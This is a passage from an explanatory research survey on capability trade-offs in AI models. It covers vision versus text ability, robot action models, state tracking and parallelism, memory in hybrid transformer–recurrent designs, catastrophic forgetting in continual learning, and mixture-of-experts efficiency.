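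Developers can also add vision to a finished language model, and the share of text in the training data then matters even more. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that when 70% of the data in this later training was text, the model's text scores stayed within a point of a text-only control. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a text-only model on a further 50 billion tokens. When 80% of these were text, its text loss settled, but when only 20% were text, the loss jumped and did not settle. A model forgets less if its new training includes the kind of data it has already learned from, and the same would be true if the new material were also text.

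### Whether seeing improves reasoning in text

One of these experiments supports LeCun's suspicion that text leaves something out. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, the models trained on images were consistently better at spatial questions written entirely in words. Such a question might ask whether the lamp is left of the sofa if the sofa is right of the table. However, the models used at most 3 billion parameters at a time, and a larger model trained on more text might learn the same skill without images.

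The images also came with text, and a caption such as "a cat under a chair" teaches something about space even without the picture. To separate the effect of the images from that of the text, *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs in which the model received either images or meaningless padding. The runs with images did better in coding, commonsense reasoning and general understanding, but overall scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same, so either these gains were small or scores in other subjects were slightly lower.

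*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) shows that differences in training text can also make images seem to harm language learning. Its models are small, learn from limited data and pass their input through the same layers several times. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, a text-only model scored about 3.9 points higher than one trained with images and different text. When the researchers removed the images but kept the multimodal model's text and training schedule, the score fell by another 1.85 points on average. The change in text was therefore a major cause of the lower score, and the images apparently helped slightly, if they had any effect. With only three runs of each model, the true effect of the images could be anywhere from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

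So grounding may improve some reasoning in text, most likely reasoning about space. None of these experiments tested whether acting in the world adds anything beyond looking at pictures of it.

Some abilities require seeing and hearing or reading at the same time. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained tiny networks on pictures of four digits and recordings of four spoken digits. One task was to add the last digit in the picture to the last digit in the recording and report the final digit of the sum. Neither source helps alone, because a pictured 3 could lead to any answer from 0 to 9, depending on the spoken digit.

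More unpaired pictures and recordings never made the networks better at adding. The networks did no better than chance until they had seen roughly 2,900 different pairs, with enough repetition. Networks that saw all the pairs at the start of training learned to add but later forgot how. Leaving all the pairs until the end led to less learning than spreading them throughout training.

The claim that abilities must be built together is partly right in the narrow case of skills that combine vision and language. A developer can train vision and language separately, but teaching a model to combine them requires examples that involve both. Those examples can come after the separate training, as they did with models such as Flamingo.

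### From describing the world to moving in it

PaLM-E, which Google introduced in 2023, is the best-known early example of a language model that lost language ability when it was trained to see and act. Its developers converted images and robot sensor readings into the same internal form as words, fed them into the language model PaLM, and trained the combined system on robot tasks and web data. The system wrote a plan one step at a time, and separate software moved the robot. On tests of writing text, the smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of the original language model's performance, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4%.

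A larger model can apparently learn the new skill with less interference, as with languages. The team could also prevent the loss by keeping PaLM's weights fixed and training only the parts that fed images into it, but that version sometimes did poorly on robot tasks.

Newer systems called vision-language-action models produce the movements themselves, often by adding a new network to a pretrained one. The new network starts with random values, so its early errors are large and not very informative. Training uses these errors to adjust the pretrained network too, which can overwrite what it had learned about words and objects.

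Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, protect the pretrained network in three steps:

1. They convert recorded robot movements into tokens and train the pretrained network to predict them, just as it predicts words. It learns about movement from a familiar kind of exercise.
2. They mix in general material, such as questions about photographs, so that the network keeps practising its earlier skills.
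3. They add a smaller network, the "action expert", which reads the pretrained network's internal activity and turns it into smooth movements. They block its corrections from flowing back.

When the robot is working, the action expert produces the movements directly, which is faster than writing them out token by token. The earlier model π0, which lacked this protection, needed about 7.5 times as many training steps to perform as well. Robots trained with the new method also followed spoken or written instructions better. Freezing the pretrained network failed because it had never learned anything about robot movements, so the new method lets the network change but controls which corrections can change it.

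In *Actions as Language* (2025), Hancock and colleagues at Princeton argue that models forget because robot data look nothing like the text and images of pretraining. So instead of adding an action network, they rewrite the robot data in ordinary language before training. The model learns to name the next part of the task, describe the direction of movement, and then write the movement as numbers. Because this is close to what the model can already do, they can leave the original weights fixed and train only a small set of adjustments to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

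The resulting model kept most of its ability to answer questions about images and could follow instructions in languages that the robot data didn't include. However, it was slow because it had to write out each movement, so it may be suitable for picking up objects but not for catching them.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses one model, the planner, to reason about the task and write instructions, and a second to turn them into movements. The planner doesn't have to learn motor commands, so it forgets less of what it had already learned. But as with teams of agents, the second model doesn't receive anything the planner leaves out of its instructions.

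These methods are good evidence that much of the damage comes from how developers train robot models. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because their developers mostly tested whether the models could follow instructions, handle unfamiliar objects and answer questions about images. A model that passes these tests may still have become worse at algebra. By late 2026 some general-purpose models could control robots to a degree, as Fable 5.2 did with the simulated two-armed robot. But without a version of Fable trained less on vision and action, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much, if at all, learning that skill weakened its other abilities.

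### Lagging behind without competing

The leading models still make odd mistakes with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and similar versions of a question.

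Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that reasoning can't recover information the model failed to take in. If the model missed the steam over one mug, its count will be wrong however long it reasons. This would be the kind of bottleneck Khoja and Hiscott suspected in visual intelligence tests.

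The exam is weak evidence of how often models misread pictures in ordinary use, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra outscored people on *FlowBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about how a scene changes when something moves. It answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions involving exact distances, compared with 71.3%. People often answered as though nothing had moved. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different sets of questions.

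A model can be good at some visual skills and bad at others. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and it stayed low even in models with much better overall scores. GPT-6 Astra was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at judging colours, despite its strength elsewhere.

An ability can lag because developers have spent less on it or used a poor method, so none of this shows that vision competes with reasoning. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months. They also got much better at mathematics over the same period. We would expect both to improve if the weaker ability had lagged only for those reasons, but larger budgets could have hidden a trade-off.

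*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* makes a more direct comparison by adding vision to the same language model in several ways. One used a ready-made vision encoder, a network that converts images into a form the language model can use, and another trained a new encoder from scratch. The ready-made encoder did worse, mainly at reading text in images, interpreting charts and answering questions that depend on visual detail. The researchers suspect that it misses fine detail and that its output doesn't suit a model that has already learned to rely on text. Although the new encoder gave the model better vision, the model's text scores stayed within a point of the text-only control's.

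## Does handling time well conflict with fast training and stable memory?

Discussions of temporal reasoning in AI often conflate tracking change, exact recall and learning after deployment. Knowing which of a magician's shuffled cups hides the ball requires tracking change, while repeating a phone number from the first page of a long letter requires exact recall. Tracking change may conflict with fast training, exact recall may conflict with a small memory, and learning after deployment may conflict with keeping old skills.

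### Why parallel training makes it harder to follow the cups

Most language models are based on the transformer, which passes every token of a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token use information from all the earlier ones. During training the whole text already exists, so chips can process thousands of tokens at once. This parallelism is a major reason training on trillions of tokens is affordable.

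Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the one in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, and stays there. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, the ball would have ended up in position 3, so the order matters.

The obvious method is to apply one swap after another, which takes as many dependent steps as there are swaps. A team of helpers could do better by combining neighbouring swaps. "Swap 1 and 3, then 3 and 5" amounts to a single rearrangement that sends position 1 to 5, 3 to 1 and 5 to 3. The helpers can combine all the pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, so

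rounds needed = log₂(number of swaps)

Handling 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, formalized this intuition by proving that a transformer with limited numerical precision that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, given enough components working in parallel. Following five cups through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, and most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve it. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they called this the parallelism tradeoff.

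The cups stand in for many practical tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other problem in the same family can be converted into tracking the rearrangements of five or more objects. These problems include following a variable's value through a computer program and knowing who has which coin after the characters in a story have traded several times.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though, because it depends on a conjecture about circuits and concerns exact answers on inputs that can be arbitrarily long. A million swaps can be combined in only 20 rounds, so a model with dozens of layers might in principle handle long sequences. Merrill and Sabharwal also mention that the limit could help by narrowing what a network might learn, although they had no evidence for this.

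In experiments, however, transformers do have difficulty. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trained small networks on sequences of rearrangements of five objects and measured how many layers each kind needed to get at least 90% of the sequences right. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while a traditional recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, needed only one.

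### Writing down the intermediate steps

A transformer can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. In the cup problem, it could write the ball's position after each swap, for example "3, 5, 5". It makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes, and it can read what it wrote before. It therefore has to apply only one swap per pass, and the text serves as its memory of where the ball is.

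Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. For an input of n tokens:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, as far as anyone knows |
| Proportional to n | Tracking any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
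| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer can carry out any computation if it can take unlimited steps, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The limit on what a transformer can compute therefore applies to a single pass, and reasoning models make many passes.

The drawback is that these passes run one after another. A model that writes a position for each of 1,000 swaps needs at least 1,000 passes, and adding chips doesn't let the last pass start before the others finish. Pretraining stays parallel because the text already exists. Training by reward is harder to parallelize because the model has to generate its own attempts before anyone can score them. Written steps therefore move the sequential work from pretraining to later training and use.

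A model can also repeat some of its layers without writing anything, which researchers call looping or latent thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes results showing that a looped transformer can do whatever a deterministic written chain can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows only as log n. This fits the cup example, in which 10 rounds of combining replace 1,024 written positions.

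### Better recurrent updates

The other way round the limit is to change the architecture. A recurrent network keeps a state, which is a fixed set of numbers, and updates it after each token. In a traditional recurrent network, the update is nonlinear, so the network has to finish one update before it can start the next. That makes training on long texts slow. Newer networks use a linear update,

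new state = A × old state + b

where A is a table of numbers (a matrix) and both A and b can depend on the current token. Two such updates in a row combine into a single update of the same form. Chips can therefore combine them in pairs, like the helpers with the swaps, and train the network nearly as fast as a transformer.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that early linear networks, such as Mamba, were no better than transformers at this kind of problem in theory, and in practice they too needed more layers for longer sequences. Mamba's A multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor. Multiplying by a series of factors gives the same result in any order, but the cups' final positions depend on the order of the moves. Letting A depend on the token in a richer way solved the problem with one layer, and the computation could still run in parallel. They left open whether such a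 network would train well at the scale of a real language model.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, found a surprisingly small fix, which is to let the model multiply its state by negative numbers. To track a light switch, for example, a model can store 1 for on and −1 for off, and multiply by −1 at each press. Mamba and its relatives allowed only factors between 0 and 1, which can shrink a number but never flip its sign.

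Another linear network, DeltaNet, had the same restriction in a form that matters for the cups. If two cups contain (1, 0), so that the ball is under the first, DeltaNet's update can change this to

(1 − β/2, β/2)

where β is a number that the network chooses for each token. Since β could be at most 1, the closest DeltaNet could get to a swap was (0.5, 0.5), which leaves half a ball under each cup. Grazzi and colleagues let β go up to 2, which gives (0, 1), a perfect swap. The change adds no computation.

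They tested it on deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, training on strings of up to 40 digits and testing on longer ones of up to 256. DeltaNet and Mamba went from guessing to perfect scores, while a transformer did hardly better than chance. For the five objects, one layer of the new DeltaNet was enough when every token described a single swap. When a token could rearrange three objects at once, all the models did much worse. An arbitrary rearrangement of five objects can take four swaps, and each swap a network performs per token adds computation. Versions of DeltaNet with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably, were about as good as the original at ordinary text, and were better at predicting code and mathematics.

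Fast training is therefore compatible with tracking the cups, and models can do more than the transformer's limits suggested before they have to give up parallelism. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates where that tradeoff begins. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the number of parallel rounds needed is proportional to 16 to 20 for a transformer and probably to the square of that, 256 to 400, for a nonlinear network. The best linear networks need at most about three times as many rounds as a transformer.

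In exchange, nonlinear networks can solve harder problems. In one of the paper's tests, a network is given a set of points, each with at most one arrow leading to another point, and must decide whether the arrows lead from a given start to a given end. All the networks learned to do this for up to 100 points, but only the nonlinear one remained nearly perfect for up to 300. The networks were small and the puzzle is artificial, so it is unclear how much a language model would gain from being nonlinear. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) notes that a nonlinear network must generally still process text token by token during pretraining. It explores ways to do more of each update in parallel, which would make each step faster without reducing the number of steps.

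### How much memory exact recall takes

A network can follow the cups by storing only the current position, without remembering any of the swaps. But exact recall requires storing every item that might be asked for, as when someone may have to repeat any phone number in a directory.

Attention does this by storing two lists of numbers for every token, a key for finding it and a value for what it contains. For one layer,

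memory = 2 × tokens × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are parts of the layer that search the text separately. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give figures based on Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. With 32,768 tokens, 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, a layer needs 512 mebibytes (MiB), or about 537 million bytes. Twice as much text needs twice as much memory. A recurrent layer of a comparable model has 30 heads, each with a table of 96 by 192 numbers, and needs 1.05 MiB whether the text is a paragraph or a library.

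Developers can shrink the memory that attention uses. If groups of four heads share their keys and values, the 512 MiB falls to 128 MiB, though it still grows with the length of the text. If the layer also keeps only the latest 4,096 tokens, it needs 16 MiB but can't look up anything older.

The recurrent layer saves memory by storing everything in the same table. A table with 96 rows can keep at most 96 items completely separate. Beyond that, new items interfere with old ones unless the network discards something. What to keep can be selected, but only before the network receives the question.

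In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) studied a simple test of recall, copying a string. They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size, whereas any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. When they trained small models to copy, the transformers learned more efficiently and did better on strings longer than those in training. They found a similar difference in pretrained language models, where a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up numbers in a phone book, provided the book was long enough.

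Simran Arora and her colleagues examined the choices between these extremes in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024). Their model, Based, combines a compressed summary of the whole text with exact attention to the most recent words. By enlarging these two parts, they could gradually improve recall until it matched that of full attention, but the model then needed more memory. With 1.3 billion parameters, Based scored about 6 points higher than Mamba on recall tasks and generated text with 24 times the throughput of a transformer that used a fast implementation of attention. Throughput depends on memory partly because a chip that stores less for each user can serve more users at once.

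This is one of the clearest trade-offs in the whole debate, and average scores can hide it. Grazzi and colleagues reproduce results for a transformer and a Mamba model that both had 1.3 billion parameters and the same training data:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standard language tests | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Finding facts in web pages | 66.6 | 41.4 |
| Finding facts in documents about medical devices | 27.4 | 6.2 |
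| Answering questions about a passage | 31.5 | 35.2 |

The two models are almost equal on average, but Mamba is far behind at extracting details from long documents. It is slightly ahead at answering questions about a passage, so it isn't worse at every reading task.

### Hybrid models

Attention is good at recall and the improved recurrent layers are good at tracking change, so developers have begun to use both in one model. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 combine the two in a similar way.

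The memory saving follows from the proportions. In a 32-layer model with the layer sizes given earlier, attention in every layer would need 32 × 512 = 16,384 MiB for 32,768 tokens. With 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones, the total is

8 × 512 + 24 × 1.05 ≈ 4,121 MiB

or about 75% less. Moonshot reported the same maximum saving for Kimi Linear and up to six times the speed of generation with a million tokens of context. It also reported higher scores than a full-attention model trained in the same way. The memory of a hybrid still grows with the text, but a quarter as fast.

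Merrill, Li and colleagues tested small models on both abilities, separately and together. In the combined task, five variables each point to an entry in a long list of zeros and ones. The program swaps the variables repeatedly, and the model must then report the entry that one of them points to.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the swaps | Falls quickly as swaps increase | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
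| Look up an entry in the list | Nearly perfect | 68% with 128 entries | Perfect |
| Follow the swaps, then look up the entry | Falls | Falls | Nearly perfect |

Guessing would give 50% on the lookup. Without the fix from Grazzi and colleagues, the hybrid's score on the combined task fell to 57% with 128 swaps. The paper also proves that, given the usual conjectures about circuits, neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve the combined task at every length, while a hybrid can. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models that write out their reasoning. It proves, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that hybrids need fewer written steps for some tasks.

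The same team then trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, in nearly the same way as the transformer Olmo 3. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, which tests the use of long texts, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, and 85.0 with a newer method of extending the context. At 4,000 tokens, it scored about three points lower than Olmo 3.

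Olmo Hybrid replaced only the three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers that could already attend to just the latest 4,096 tokens. It kept every layer that could attend to the entire text, so these results don't prove that attention can be replaced without reducing recall. It is also unclear whether better tracking of change explains the faster learning, because hybrids without the fix learned about as efficiently in smaller experiments.

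Olmo Hybrid also did worse at long reasoning after post-training. It solved about 10% of the problems in the 2024 edition of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 23.5% for Olmo 3, though it remained better at recalling knowledge. Merrill and colleagues point out that they used a post-training recipe designed for the transformer, and that small rounding errors can build up in the recurrent state. A better recipe may close the gap. But MiniMax, another Chinese company, returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025 after finding that its hybrid designs were weaker at reasoning in several steps. Hybrids have clearly improved the tradeoff between memory and recall, but it is still uncertain whether they weaken reasoning.

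### Learning without forgetting

A model may recall a text perfectly without having learned anything from it, because its stored keys and values disappear when the conversation ends and its weights are unchanged. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis described current models as "frozen" before deployment. Notes stored outside a model don't change its skills.

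Changing the weights is risky because new learning can overwrite old learning. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. It soon lost the ability to add one. They called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting can do more damage than ordinary interference. In the earlier example of a model with a single parameter, w, the errors on two tasks were (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², and the best compromise gave an error of 1 on each. Training on the second task after the first moves w from 1 all the way to −1, and the error on the first task rises from 0 to 4. A developer can resist this by penalising changes to the old answer, so that the model minimises

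(w + 1)² + λ × (w − 1)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 3, the best value of w is 0.5. The error on the old task is then only 0.25, but the error on the new one is 2.25. A strong penalty makes the model stable and a weak one makes it plastic, meaning able to learn. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg named this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A large network may have room for weights that suit both tasks, but the difficulty is getting there without practising the old one.

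A network can also lose plasticity without gaining any stability. In "Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning", published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues gave networks thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs, such as two breeds of dog. The researchers tested each network only on its current task, so forgetting earlier ones couldn't lower its score. Accuracy on new tasks still fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. More and more of the network's units had stopped responding usefully, and the weights had grown large and hard to change.

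Dohare's team prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least-used units to random values, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. The result counts against a simple trade-off between stability and plasticity, because the ordinary networks lost plasticity without gaining stability. However, the resets don't protect old skills, and these networks were much smaller than a language model and had no broad pretraining.

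### How the training method affects forgetting

Post-training is a short form of continual learning that every major language model goes through, so it shows what happens when developers teach a broadly capable model something specific. In "Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?", Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on science questions, coding, planning and following instructions to see whether getting better at mathematics had also made them better at other tasks. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had gained little on the other tasks, and some had got worse.

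The team then trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics in two ways. One version imitated a larger model's worked solutions. The other tried the problems itself and received a reward for right answers. Both improved at mathematics, but the version trained by reward also improved at other kinds of reasoning and kept its general abilities, while the version trained by imitation often lost some of them. Since both versions trained on mathematics, the subject can't have caused the loss. The imitation-trained version's internal activity and choice of words had also moved much further from the original model's.

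Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal (2025) give an explanation in "RL's Razor". They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model's behaviour on the new task, and that reward training tends to find a nearby solution. A common measure of the distance is the KL divergence:

distance = Σ new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by method A in 30% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Reward training makes the successful attempts more frequent. If A and B grow in proportion until the failures disappear, the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Each probability is 2.5 times what it was, so the distance is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the developer instead trains the model to imitate solutions that all use B, the distance is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Both trained models get every answer right, but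 the one trained by imitation changed much more.

Shenfeld's team tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could be fully correct in many ways. How much it forgot about clothing depended almost entirely on its distance from its starting point, whichever training method they used. When they chose the examples to keep that distance as small as possible, imitation caused even less forgetting than reward training did.

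The same relationship was weaker but still clear in language models with a few billion parameters. When both methods reached the same score on a new task, training with rewards preserved more of the models' old skills than training by imitation. The conflict between learning and remembering therefore comes partly from how developers train the models, as it did with robot models.

Reward training can still do harm, as the drop in abstention during the last stage of Tülu's training showed. A model can keep its coding and science scores but lose a habit that nobody is testing, even if it stays close to the original model on the new task.

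### Recent attempts at continual learning

Reward training needs a way to score answers, which many jobs don't offer. In January 2026 Shenfeld and three co-authors published a method for learning from examples without straying far from the original model. They call it self-distillation fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. The same model, with an example solution in its context, assigns its own probabilities to each word of that answer.
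3. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards the ones it gives when it can see the example.

The model learns from its own attempts, as in reward training, so it doesn't have to copy someone else's style. In experiments, the method taught new skills and facts better than plain imitation and caused much less forgetting. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. But the method can only work if the model already knows how to use an example when it sees one, so it would help less with a skill the model can't pick up from a demonstration.

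Other researchers limit which parts of the model can change. In October 2025 a team that included researchers at Meta gave a language model a large memory made of many slots. Each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, the team updated only the slots that the fact used unusually heavily. After the model learned a set of new facts this way, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they trained all the weights and 71% with low-rank adaptation. This is strong evidence that separating new knowledge from old reduces forgetting, at least for facts. A skill such as negotiating or debugging probably draws on much more of the network, so it may be harder to confine to a few slots.

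Neither method has been tested on anything like an employee's first year, in which she learns thousands of small things in no particular order, with no marked boundaries between lessons. The decline that Dohare and colleagues measured built up over many hundreds of tasks, so a model that shows no damage after a handful of tasks could still decline later.

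## Does efficiency compete with capability?

Many ways to stop abilities from interfering with each other, such as building a larger model or letting it reason for longer, use more computation. How much that matters for AGI depends on whether efficiency is part of intelligence or only affects how much a system costs to build and run.

François Chollet thinks it is part of intelligence. In his 2019 essay "On the Measure of Intelligence", he argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because a developer can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, amounts roughly to

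intelligence = average across tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

A program that stored the right move for every chess position would play perfectly but have no intelligence by this measure, because it would never have to handle a position it hadn't been given.

Another view is that developers can improve efficiency later. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *From AGI to ASI*. They expect that even if the best models stop improving, almost anyone will be able to afford work that now requires very expensive AI runs.

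Both views could be right, because they concern different resources. Chollet's formula has no term for money or electricity, so a price cut doesn't make a system more intelligent by that measure. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but that count leaves out all the training the model had before it started playing.

### Saving one resource by spending another

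A developer who saves one resource often spends more of another:

| Resource | A way to save it | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train on the same text repeatedly | The model may memorise the text instead of learning from it |
| Training compute | Use only some of the model's parameters for each token | More memory, and more varied data |
| Answering compute | Train a smaller model for longer | More training data and compute |
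| Energy | Run the chips more slowly, or buy newer ones | Time or money |

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only a few groups of parameters, or experts, for each token, but they can use data less efficiently. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The smallest models trained on about 1.6 billion tokens in total, with varying amounts of unique text. Repeating the same text eight times did little harm to the dense model's performance, while that of the mixture-of-experts models began to decline at four repetitions. They still outperformed the dense model at 16 repetitions but fell behind at 32, when only about 50 million tokens were unique.

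This probably happens because the router settles early in training on which expert handles which text, so each expert is repeatedly trained on the same small portion and memorises it. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the problem, and with enough of this the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after 64 repetitions, though nothing fully made up for the lack of new text.

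Energy also has to be counted separately. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses roughly 3 megawatt-hours in 18 years. Researchers at Google and Berkeley estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 once for all its users, whereas each person learns separately, so the comparison depends on whether energy is counted per mind or per user.

### Dividing a training budget between knowledge and reasoning

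The computation needed to train a dense model is approximately

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one twice as large on half as much text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that the best balance between model size and data depends on the ability. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. For a given budget, larger models were better for answering questions about facts, while more data was better for programming, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

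They attribute the difference to knowledge being harder to compress. A model has to store each person's birthplace separately, but a method for sorting a list works on any list. The difference could also have come from the training data, which contained about three times as much factual text as code, so the team varied the mixture. They found that factual questions still favoured larger models when both skills had the same share of relevant text, but they had the resources to run this check only at the smallest budget.

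The conflict is real but probably modest. The best model size differed between test sets by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by somewhat more than 10% at the three largest. Roberts and colleagues also mention a finding by Llama 3's developers that performance depends less on the exact model size at large budgets. A developer who chooses a compromise size may therefore lose little of either ability.

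### Why extra experts help memory more than reasoning

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be measured by its total parameters or by the "active" ones it uses for a given token. Adding experts increases the total with almost no extra computation. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) studied which abilities benefit from this.

In one experiment, small models had to memorise a phone book of invented names and numbers. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The number of entries a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times that many. When the task was to find the shortest route through a network of 50 points, adding experts helped little, but widening the model, which increases its active parameters, helped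 consistently.

Memorisation is easy to divide among experts. Suppose a model has to learn a million unrelated examples and represents each input with 100 numbers. If it has 100 experts, each needs to learn only 10,000 examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proof by Jelassi and colleagues implies that this model needs about 20,000 active parameters, half in the expert and half in the router, compared with about a million for a dense model.

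Reasoning about a network of points requires combining many connections at once. Attention gathers information from the text into a list of numbers. Each expert works only from that list, and adding experts doesn't make it longer. A proof for one-layer models shows that if the list is too short, no number of experts can work out whether two points are linked through a third.

The same pattern appeared when they trained language models on ordinary text. With equal total parameters, mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on mathematics and common sense. The mixture-of-experts models used far less computation, so this comparison shows that extra experts are a poor substitute for active parameters in reasoning, but not that adding experts makes reasoning worse.

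Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, did find an absolute loss. They trained models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept improving the models' predictions of the training text and their answers to trivia questions, but past a certain point it made them worse at school mathematics. Programming followed a similar pattern in a separate set of models. Taking the most common of 128 answers raised the scores but did not remove the decline, and training with rewards did not remove it either.

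Performance in mathematics peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. With more experts, each is trained on less of the text, perhaps enough to store a fact but too little to learn a general method. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data might favour more experts, even for reasoning.

A later result supports that qualification. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found that small mixture-of-experts models beat a dense model with more than three times as many active parameters, on reasoning and overall. By their formula for training compute, one of these models saw roughly 200 tokens per total parameter, so its experts had plenty of data.

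The line between memorising and reasoning is also less clear than these studies suggest. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a description, as memorising, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning.

Developers who choose designs by how well models predict text overall can easily miss a loss in one ability. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that at all five training budgets it examined, the models that predicted text best had more parameters in total but used fewer at a time. A model with such a design might be excellent at trivia but only average at mathematics.

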